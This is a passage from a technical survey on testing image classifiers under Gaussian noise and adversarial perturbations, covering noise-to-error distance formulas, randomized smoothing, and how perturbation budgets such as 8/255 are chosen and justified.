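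An average error rate of 1% could mean that the classifier gets each picture wrong on 1 in 100 noise draws, or that it gets 1 in 100 pictures wrong on every draw. These cases can only be distinguished by testing the same pictures with repeated draws.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) drew one Gaussian noise vector for each picture and scaled it up until the model made an error. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the median ℓ2 length of the noise at that point was 39.0, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.10 on a 224 by 224 picture. Uniform noise gave a median of 39.1, so the shape of the distribution hardly mattered.

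### What the test is for

Gaussian noise is a simple but approximate model of camera noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, note that it can appear in low light. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, point out that many small independent disturbances sum to something close to Gaussian. Shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light, differs in that it varies with brightness, and Hendrycks and Dietterich test it separately.

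The Gaussian noise test also measures average-case performance, whereas attacks measure the worst case. The average matters more for a camera in a dark warehouse, because its noise is random and not designed to fool the classifier. Average-case performance is a poor guide to security against someone who can choose the perturbation.

Noise also serves as a control for an attack. If a random perturbation of the same size lowers accuracy as much as the attack does, the attack's effect comes from its size, not its direction. A good control for an ℓ∞ attack keeps the size of each pixel's change and flips its sign at random, which preserves both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms before clipping. Gaussian noise can match only the ℓ2 norm, with σ set to that norm divided by √n, where n is the number of input values.

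### Why σ and ε are not comparable

Unlike a perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget, Gaussian noise has no maximum change per pixel value. With σ = 0.1, one or two values in a CIFAR-10 image typically change by more than 0.35. The ℓ2 length of the noise is more predictable. It is close to σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. Here that is about 5.54, and it typically varies by only about 0.07 between draws. But a random perturbation is far less likely to cause an error than an adversarial one of the same length.

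For a linear model on CIFAR-10 whose weights all have the same magnitude, FGSM has about 55 times the effect of random changes. The factor is somewhat smaller if the n weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The average size of a weight is then s√(2/π), or about 0.80s, so a sign perturbation of size ε moves the score by about 0.80εns. Noise with σ = ε has the same ℓ2 length but moves the score by a random amount with standard deviation εs√n. The ratio is

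0.80εns / (εs√n) = √(2n/π).

For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072), the sign perturbation moves the score about 44 times as far as the noise typically does. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, the factor is about 310. To move the CIFAR-10 score as far as FGSM does at 1/255, the noise would need a σ of about 44/255, or 0.17.

In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended this comparison to nonlinear classifiers. They proved that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √n times as long as the smallest error-causing perturbation to cause an error. A classifier can therefore still label an image correctly under a lot of random noise, even if a very small perturbation in the right direction would cause an error.

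They also studied an intermediate case, in which an attack can only combine m random directions. The smallest perturbation it can find is then about √(n/m) times the unrestricted minimum, which is only ten times the minimum when m is 1% of n.

In experiments on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted values, for m between n and n/100. These results do not cover a single random direction, and the proof for that case needs a much flatter boundary. Two separate studies allow a rough check of it. Rusak and colleagues found a median noise length of 39.0 for ResNet-50, which is 300 times the median distance of 0.13 that Brendel and colleagues found with their attack on an ordinary ResNet-50. The predicted ratio, √n, is 388, so the prediction has the right order of magnitude.

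### From the noise error rate to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used a formula that links a picture's error rate under noise, μ, to its ℓ2 distance d from the nearest error:

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula is exact for a linear model without clipping, because the boundary is flat and only movement straight towards it can cause an error. Under Gaussian noise, that movement is a normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. The noise causes an error if the movement exceeds d, which has probability μ = Φ(−d/σ). Solving for d gives the formula.

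If 1% of noise draws at σ = 0.1 cause errors, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the original image. On CIFAR-10, the noisy images are about 5.54 from the original, or 24 times as far.

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 16% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. If the nearest error is 0.5 away, noise with σ = 0.1 can cause only about three errors in ten million draws. Ordinary noise tests can't measure a rate that low, so a classifier can be highly accurate under noise and still make errors very close to the original picture.

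#### How well the formula fits

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each test picture, they found the σ at which 1% of noise draws caused errors, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For ordinary models and models trained on noise, most of the distances to these errors were close to the linear prediction. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as one would expect from the errors that random noise causes, and strange features in the decision boundary aren't needed to explain the distance.

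The comparison is limited because PGD may miss the nearest error, the search stopped at a distance of 1, and each plotted point was the median of 50 pictures, which hides differences between them. On one ImageNet picture, 0.1% of noise draws at σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found an error with a different label at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle". The error rate for one wrong class therefore can't be used as the picture's total error rate.

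### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The formula assumes a flat boundary, but a related theorem holds for every classifier. Suppose that noise around a picture causes errors at a rate μ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that

median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The right-hand side is the same as before, but the distance is now measured from the noisy pictures instead of the original. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within 0.23 of an error. This is true of any architecture or training method with the same error rate. The bound still holds with clipping, because clipping never moves two pictures farther apart.

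The reason is geometric. The region of errors can have many shapes for the same error rate. The theorem shows that a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, has the fewest noisy pictures within a given distance of an error.

Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy versions of each test picture and ran 200 steps of PGD from each. For all five models, the median distance from a noisy picture to an error was already close to the theorem's limit. That distance can therefore increase much only if the model makes fewer errors under noise. The theorem does not limit the distance from the original picture to an error in the same way, so a model could in principle have a large error-free region around the original and still fail often under noise.

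### Where adversarially trained models depart from the formula

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model departed most from the linear prediction. Its errors were farther from the original pictures than its error rate in noise implied. It was also much more accurate in noise than an ordinary model, averaging 82.8% across five severities of shot noise, compared with 59.3% for the ordinary model.

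Their MNIST model departs much further. Ford and colleagues measured its accuracy at 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model, even though the MNIST model is far more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the ordinary one. It seems to have learned to threshold pixel values, which removes most changes of up to 0.3, but before clipping, this noise changes about a third of the values by more than 0.3.

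ImageNet results are further evidence that adversarial training does not generally help against noise. Rusak and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 corruptions, three of them noise. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 39.2% accuracy, and an adversarially trained one averaged 29.1%. Without the noise corruptions, the averages were 42.3% and 32.0%, which implies accuracies of about 27% and 17.5% on the three types of noise. Part of this drop is a general loss of accuracy, since the adversarially trained model also did worse on clean images.

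Training on noise gives some protection against attacks, but much less than adversarial training does. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on noise with σ = 0.5 and measured 28.1% accuracy against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level. The ordinary model scored 18.1% and the adversarially trained one scored 58.5%.

#### A cheap check for gradient masking

Testing with noise doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking cannot hide the errors it finds. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that later attacks had broken, including JPEG compression, pixel deflection and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test, which takes minutes, would have raised doubts about all of them.

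A lack of improvement in noise can indicate masking but doesn't prove it. The adversarially trained MNIST model would fail this check, although it did well in Croce and Hein's tests. Passing the check also proves little, because a model trained on noise can do well in noise and still fail under attack.

### How testers choose σ

Many studies take their noise levels from ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied each corruption to the ImageNet validation pictures at five severities, because real corruptions vary in intensity. For Gaussian noise, the severities have these standard deviations:

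| Severity | σ | In grey levels | ℓ2 length at 224 by 224, before clipping | Share of mid-grey values clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 31 | almost none |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 47 | almost none |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 70 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 101 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 147 | 19% |

Even the mildest noise level is large compared with the usual attack budgets. Clipping reduces the noise most in dark and bright areas. On a black pixel, it removes every negative change, which is half of the draws, so at high severities the noise in a picture with large black areas is much lower than the nominal σ.

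Severity 5, the highest level, may be too strong for some purposes. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for editing what vision models represent, excluded it because the corruption often hides the object. In its tests, the accuracy of CLIP, OpenAI's image encoder trained on pictures and their captions, dropped visibly under Gaussian noise from severity 3. The main noise tests used severity 4.

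The objection matters because the test assumes that noise leaves the correct label unchanged. If nobody can recognise the object, a wrong answer is not clearly the model's fault. But noise with σ near 0.38 does not generally destroy the information in a picture. Ford and colleagues trained an Inception v3 model on noise with σ = 0.4, and it correctly classified 65.2% of ImageNet test pictures with that much noise, compared with 74.2% of clean ones. For a new dataset, a tester can look at a sample of noisy pictures and exclude noise levels at which people cannot name the object.

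The same σ does more damage to small images because the model has fewer pixels over which to average out the noise. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.25 reached only 62.2% accuracy. ImageNet-C severities are therefore a poor default for 32 by 32 images. To imitate a particular camera, it is better to photograph a still scene repeatedly, measure how much each pixel value varies, and use that as σ.

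#### Averages and file formats

ImageNet-C results often combine the five severities into a corruption error, which is the model's error rate summed over the severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80% for Gaussian noise, but on clean pictures it makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet. The corruption error alone does not show that ResNet-50 loses much of its advantage in noise. Accuracy at each σ is easier to interpret.

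The file format can affect a model's score more than the choice of model does. ImageNet-C stores its pictures as JPEG files, and the compression slightly alters the noise. At severity 5, an Inception v3 trained on noise scored 57% when Ford and colleagues added the noise in memory and 10% on the stored files. Rusak and colleagues used the stored files so that others could reproduce their results. Either choice is reasonable, but results from the two versions are not comparable.

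It also has to be clear whether the model was trained on noise. Fine-tuning on noise with σ = 0.5 raised ResNet-50's median noise distance from 39.0 to 74.8 and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Such training may not help with other corruptions. On CIFAR-10, a network that Ford and colleagues trained with σ up to 0.1 scored 91.8% under shot noise. But it scored 58.9% under changes of contrast, compared with 92.2% for an ordinary network.

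### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also provide a guarantee against attacks. Randomised smoothing turns a classifier into a new one that adds Gaussian noise to the picture many times and returns the most common prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that this prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class under noise, and p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class. Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53, and no perturbation shorter than 0.53 can change the smoothed prediction.

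If only p_A is known, p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues' formula gives the same expression when μ = 1 − p_A, but it estimates the distance to the original network's nearest error and is exact only for a flat boundary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, R is a guaranteed lower bound on the size of the smallest change that could alter the smoothed classifier's prediction, whatever the shape of the original network's boundary. This guarantee does not apply to the original network when used without noise.

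Here σ depends on the radius the tester wants to certify. For a radius of 0.5, the network must predict the most common class on 97.7% of draws at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 or 69.1% at σ = 1. More noise lowers the required share but makes the network less accurate, so the largest σ is not always best.

The number of draws also limits the certified radius. If all 1,000 draws give the same class, the tester can be 95% confident that p_A is at least 0.997, which certifies a radius of about 2.75σ. At σ = 0.25 this radius is 0.69, even if the true p_A is much closer to 1.

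### How current encoders perform in noise

In the largest recent comparison, Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise. These are some of their results for vision transformers (ViTs), which divide a picture into square patches. The number after the slash in each model's name is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy in noise |
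|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny/16, 384 by 384 input | 78.42% | 30.50% |
| ViT-B/32, supervised | 80.71% | 65.31% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 84.53% | 71.19% |
| ViT-B/8, supervised | 85.80% | 73.50% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised, newer training recipe | 85.10% | 74.50% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 85.29% | 67.06% |
| ViT-SO150M/16, 256 by 256 input | 86.68% | 77.54% |

A model's accuracy on clean images is a poor predictor of its accuracy on noisy ones. The CLIP model and the supervised ViT-B/16 with the newer recipe differ by 0.2 points on clean images but by 7.4 points on noisy ones.

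Kim and colleagues recommend larger patches, lower input resolution, average pooling and supervised ViTs over CLIP ones. They support larger patches partly by measuring how much a model's rank among the 1,174 models improves when they add noise. That measure favours models with low clean accuracy, which have more room to rise. In the table, models with smaller patches are more accurate on both noisy and clean images. Someone choosing among these pretrained models should therefore compare their accuracy on noisy images rather than their change in rank. However, larger filters in the first layer did raise accuracy on noisy images in controlled experiments with ResNet-50.

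The evidence on resolution is stronger. In 9 of Kim and colleagues' 12 pairs of ViTs, the version with the smaller input was more accurate in noise, although it was always less accurate on clean pictures. Average pooling helps because averaging k values with independent noise divides the variance of the noise by k, whereas taking their maximum tends to select values that the noise has raised. Replacing max pooling with average pooling in the first layers of a ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on noisy test images of aircraft from 27.3% to 43.1%.

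#### Why CLIP models do worse

Kim and colleagues trace CLIP's weakness mainly to input normalisation. CLIP divides the colour channels by standard deviations of about 0.26 to 0.28, while many supervised ViTs divide by 0.5. The same pixel noise is therefore up to 1.91 times as large when it reaches a CLIP network as when it reaches one of those ViTs.

They fine-tuned several models on a dataset of pet photographs with each set of constants. Switching the constants to 0.5 raised the noisy test accuracy of six CLIP models by between 6 and 22 points, for example from 54.0% to 75.6%. The six then scored between 75.6% and 87.2%, still below two supervised models that scored 88.2% and 91.9% with CLIP's own constants. Normalisation explains a large part of the difference, but the training data or method probably matters too.

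#### Measuring features instead of errors

An encoder can also be tested without a classifier. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares the features of original and perturbed images by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two feature vectors point in the same direction. It tests CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. The comparison needs no labels, but a change in the features does not always change the predicted class.

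According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's features vary less, both within and between classes, as corruptions grow more severe. This makes images of different classes harder to separate. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its encoder has the best ImageNet-C score of those it compares, including its predecessor DINOv2. That score also covers blur, weather and digital corruptions, so DINOv3 may not be the best of them under Gaussian noise.

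## How perturbation budgets are chosen

The tester must set ε before running FGSM or PGD, and a Carlini-Wagner distance is hard to interpret until someone decides which distances are worrying. Most testers choose ε from a short list of conventional values for each dataset and norm. Some of these values were introduced with a justification, while others seem to have spread because an influential paper used them.

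### The reference budgets and their origins

Scionis and colleagues list the budgets that AutoAttack users treat as standard on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table adds the usual MNIST budget and includes the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The last column gives the change to each pixel value, in grey levels, if an attack spreads the whole budget evenly.

| Dataset | Norm | Reference budget ε | Even change per value, in grey levels |
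|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 12 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ1 | 40 | 0.07 |

The MNIST value has the clearest history. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, explaining that MNIST digits are almost binary, with each pixel recording ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate a range of values 0.5 wide. At this ε, a background pixel can rise to 0.25 and an ink pixel can fall to 0.75, which leaves a clear gap between them. Mądry and colleagues later used 0.3 but didn't explain the choice in the body of their paper. The same argument applies, since ink and background still stay on opposite sides of 0.5.

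Mądry and colleagues give no specific reason for choosing 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They say only that the allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity between images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues later gave a more specific justification in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard. They took their thresholds from the literature and described them as small enough that the true label should stay the same.

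On ImageNet, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al.) used an ε of 0.007 for its panda image, which is the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the network's input scale. Later studies used up to about 16 grey levels, and RobustBench uses 4, half its CIFAR-10 value. One plausible reason for the smaller value is that the same ε tends to have more effect on larger images.

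The ℓ2 and ℓ1 values have the least justification. Scionis and colleagues list them without giving a reason. The ℓ2 values match the training budgets of models that Mądry's research group released in 2019, which probably helped make them standard. Researchers agree less on the ℓ1 values. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) used 4 on CIFAR-10, a third of the value in the table, and 20 on ImageNet, half the table's value. The ℓ0 norm, which counts changed input values, has no established benchmark.

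### Sensor precision

Goodfellow and colleagues also argued more generally that a classifier has no good reason to change its answer if every pixel value changes by less than the camera or file can record. An 8-bit image, for example, discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range.

This argument doesn't depend on assumptions about human eyesight, but it supports only very small budgets. The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is eight times the precision of the file. It roughly matches the precision of an image with 5 bits per value, which has 32 levels about 8.2/255 apart.

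Cameras are often less precise than their file format, so a tester who has measured a camera's noise might use it to defend a larger ε. But this argument is weaker for patterns that cover many pixels. A region that is 5 grey levels brighter than its surroundings can be obvious even if each pixel varies by 5 levels at random, because averaging over many pixels reduces the random variation but preserves the difference in brightness.

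### Visibility to people

Papers often call a budget imperceptible without testing whether people can see the perturbations. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested this for perturbations that protect face photographs from misuse by image generators. At each of three budgets, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, 26 volunteers compared 30 originals with their perturbed versions and either picked the one they thought was perturbed or answered that the two were the same. At 4/255, they performed at chance level.

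*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) found fairly low detection rates at larger budgets. Participants labelled each of 50 pictures, half of them perturbed, as "perturbed" or "clean". They identified 42% of the perturbed pictures at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates are hard to interpret without the share of clean pictures that people wrongly flagged, because someone who flags half of all pictures at random would catch about half of the perturbed ones.

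A second experiment in the same paper compared four attacks at ε = 16/255. Ten people each looked at 40 perturbed pictures, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick half the pictures, these figures only show how conspicuous the attacks were relative to each other. Still, they show that one attack's perturbations can be much more conspicuous than another's at the same ε.

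How visible a perturbation is also depends on the image. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), people notice changes more easily in flat areas than in textured ones, and are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. A change that is invisible in foliage may therefore be noticeable in a clear sky. To account for this, the work estimates the smallest noticeable difference at each pixel and scales the perturbation to match.

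Image-similarity measures can help compare budgets, but they don't establish what people can see. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports two, LPIPS and SSIM. LPIPS measures the distance between two images in a neural network's features, with 0 meaning no difference. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images.

| ε | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
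|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The benchmark's creators decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, even those at 8/255, and that caution seems right. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 people on pictures perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and first showed them a picture at 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed image.

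The survey's design is worth copying for a new dataset. Each set of 50 pictures included unperturbed versions, which makes it possible to count false alarms. Participants also saw an example perturbed at only 1/255 before starting, so they knew some changes would be hard to spot.

In every test, the original label must still fit the perturbed image, but many tests don't need the perturbation to be invisible. If people can see the noise but still easily recognise a horse, a classifier that labels the image "ship" has made a mistake.

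### Whether the original label still fits

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues assume that perturbations of up to 8/255 don't change the true label of a CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 image. They lower the limit to 4/255 for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, because many of its images have low contrast.

The effect of a perturbation budget depends on the image's contrast. Suppose a uniform digit is 16 grey levels brighter than a uniform background. With ε = 8/255, an attack can erase the digit completely by darkening it by 8 levels and brightening the background by 8. If the digit is only 8 levels brighter, the attack can replace it with another digit of the same contrast. With ε = 4/255, the attack can erase only differences of up to 8 levels.

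#### Human labels on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked the assumption for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained the model that leads the RobustBench list and attacked it with AutoAttack, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members labelled those attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

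The three people's accuracy averaged 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. If they had labelled the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. From this, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original label.

Their direct count of invalid pictures is lower. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labellers, including GPT-4, chose the original class, or if one person chose it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently made the picture look like another object. The rest did not show any object clearly.

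Neither figure is precise. The study used only three people, all from the research team, and it assumes perfect human accuracy on the pictures they did not label. The reported averages imply that they mislabelled more than one in ten of the clean versions, so some of the errors came from pictures that were already difficult. But the result agrees with a separate calculation by Bartoldson and colleagues, who fitted formulas to the results of many training runs. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation goes into training.

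Excluding the 727 pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. Other models need their own check because an attack produces different pictures for each model.

#### Why robust models make label changes more likely

Perturbations of the same size ε can preserve an image's correct label when the attack targets an ordinary model but change it when the target is robust. Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a small mathematical example. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 90% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of only α in the direction of the correct label.

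A classifier that averages the d weak features is more than 99% accurate if α is above 3/√d, which is about 0.054 for 3,072 features. An attack that shifts each weak feature by 2α, or about 0.11, reverses their average and makes the classifier fail almost every time. The attack doesn't change the strong feature, which stands for what a person would recognise.

A robust classifier relies on the strong feature instead. An attack has to change that feature to fool the classifier, and a large enough change will also alter what a person sees. As evidence, Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which perturbations made with ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look, while those made with robust networks could fool them even with extra time.

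Addepalli and colleagues also test larger budgets with attacks that tend to leave the object intact, such as Square Attack, the gradient-free search in AutoAttack. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, their model was 22.73% accurate under a gradient attack and 31.16% under Square Attack. Part of the difference may arise because the gradient attack changed what some images show, so their original labels no longer fit, and part because Square Attack is a weaker search. A tester would have to look at the images to separate the two.

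### The grey-image limit

At ε = 0.5, an attack can set every pixel value in any picture to 0.5. All pictures then become the same grey, so no classifier can tell them apart. On a test set with ten equally common classes, true robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

Mądry and colleagues used this limit to show that another paper had overestimated robustness when it reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, using only FGSM. That budget is more than enough to turn every test image into the same uniformly grey picture, so FGSM must have missed errors on most of the test set.

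Many photographs need a smaller perturbation than MNIST digits to become uniformly grey. If a photograph's pixel values run from 0.2 to 0.8, an attack can make it uniformly grey at ε = 0.3. That budget is usable on MNIST only because the ink and background values lie near the two ends of the scale.

Under the ℓ2 norm, turning an image grey takes a perturbation of at most 0.5√n. For CIFAR-10 this limit is 27.7, more than fifty times the reference budget, so it rules out very little in practice, even though much smaller perturbations can change the label.

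### The distance between classes

Another way to set a limit is to measure the smallest distance between pictures of different classes in the data. If that distance is 2r, a classifier could give each picture's label to every point less than r away without assigning any point two labels. It could therefore be perfectly accurate and robust on those pictures at any ε below r.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the closest training images from different classes were about 0.74 apart on MNIST, 0.21 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on SVHN under the ℓ∞ norm. The limit is half of each distance, or 0.37, 27/255 and 12/255, and the usual budgets are all within it.

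This check can rule out an ε that is too large, but an ε that passes may still be too large. Bartoldson and colleagues found that perturbations of 8/255 changed the correct labels of some CIFAR-10 pictures, though the distances seem to allow up to 27/255. This can happen because a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, so a perturbed picture can look like a different object without being close to any photograph in the dataset.

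The ℓ∞ norm makes this problem worse because it measures only the largest difference. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ strongly at some pixel, even if slight changes to the rest of the picture would mislead a person.

### Criticism of ℓp norms

All the budgets in the table are based on the assumption that a norm is a reasonable measure of how much a picture has changed. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues argued in 2018 that closeness in an ℓp norm (such as ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞) is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike.

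A small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change to be harmless. Harmless changes can be very large in these norms. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a viewer, but it can change a pixel at the edge of a white object on a black background by the full range. Some small changes also alter what people see, as in the invalid CIFAR-10 pictures.

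An ℓ1 budget does little to determine how a successful perturbation will look, because an attack can make a few large changes or many small ones within the same budget. Shirian and colleagues demonstrated this by keeping the ℓ1 budget fixed and capping the change to any single value. They tested three attacks on six ordinary models. With a cap of at most 32/255, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate, while the largest change in a picture fell by a median of 80% and the effective number of changed values nearly tripled.

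Defenders of the norms accept much of this criticism. Mądry and colleagues called better measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for research. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient. They also point out that training for it has helped with other goals, such as transferring a model to a new task and interpreting its decisions.

An error on a perturbed image is convincing evidence of a fault in the classifier when ε is small enough to preserve the image's correct label. An error after a change of 1/255 per pixel value is a fault under any sensible measure of similarity, but an error after a change of 16/255 to a low-contrast picture may not be, because the change may alter the correct label.

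Researchers have also tried limiting perturbations by other measures, including rotation, colour shift and distance in a network's features. These measures can describe some changes better than an ℓp norm, but researchers still have to choose a budget, such as how many degrees of rotation or how much feature distance to allow, usually with fewer earlier results for comparison.

### What a real attacker could do

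In a security test, the largest ε should reflect what an attacker can change and what would expose the attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies classifiers that read marks on ballots, treats perturbations below 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and those at 16/255 as unnoticeable on physical ballots. On a screen, perturbations started to be noticeable at 16/255 and were easy to detect at 32/255. A tester who looked only at digital images would therefore set the limit too low for this attack.

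A perturbation needs to be imperceptible only if a person will look at the image. An automatic upload filter may process millions of images that no person checks first, so someone trying to get a forbidden image past it can make plainly visible changes, as long as the image still serves its purpose. Justin Gilmer and colleagues raised this objection to small-perturbation research in 2018, arguing that few realistic attackers have to keep their changes imperceptible. For an upload filter, even high robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't measure resistance to the easiest attacks, such as cropping the image or covering part of it.

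An attacker can also face limits that the usual tests ignore. A program that accepts 8-bit images at the network's resolution cannot receive a change of half a grey level. A physical attack may have to work after printing, changes in lighting and camera processing. These constraints belong in the test even if they make some perturbations larger or more visible.

### Comparability with earlier work

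The simplest reason to use a reference budget is that others have used it, so a model tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can be compared with more than a hundred published results. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still uses 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet for its standard measurements.

This is a good reason to include the value, but it does not make the value right for a particular application. RobustBench tests models at the budgets most of them were trained with, which makes the comparison between defences fair. A model trained for another purpose, or at another ε, may look much better or worse at the reference budget than it would in its intended use. Scionis and colleagues call the choice of a single ε arbitrary, partly because the ranking of models can change at other values.

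Several recent papers keep the reference value and add others. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses five levels, each double the one before:

| Label | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme low | 2/255 | 0.125 |
| Low | 4/255 | 0.25 |
| Medium | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| High | 16/255 | 1.0 |
| Extreme high | 32/255 | 2.0 |

The labels are relative only to the conventional values, so the two budgets in a row aren't necessarily equally strong. For example, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 would take more than three times the "medium" ℓ2 budget. The paper also reports the average size of the perturbations that each attack produced, which shows how much of its budget each attack used.

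### Keeping models apart

A test cannot rank models if they all score close to 0% or 100%. Huang and colleagues therefore chose small budgets of 0.25 for ℓ2 and 0.375/255 for ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ budget is less than a twentieth of the CIFAR-10 value. Even then, two encoders kept fewer than 5% of their correct answers under a 50-step attack, and the researchers left them out of analyses that needed more variation.

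This is a sound reason to use a small ε when comparing models, but it does not show that the chosen perturbations matter in practice. A change of 0.375/255 is too small to store in an 8-bit image of the same resolution, so a high score at that budget is weak evidence of security.

The suitable range also depends on which models are in the test. An ε that reveals differences between ordinary models barely affects adversarially trained ones, so comparing the latter takes a larger ε, which can reduce every ordinary model's accuracy to 0%. A test that includes both kinds therefore needs several budgets. The tester should choose them in a trial run on separate images, because choosing ε after seeing the final scores makes it easy to favour one model.

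### Medical images and CLIP-type models

Teymourian and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 on five of their six datasets, following earlier work, but lowered it to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale tissue images. They wanted the perturbations to stay imperceptible and feared that larger ones might alter the true label. These reasons are sensible, but the team reports no measurement that favours 3/255 over, say, 2/255 or 4/255.

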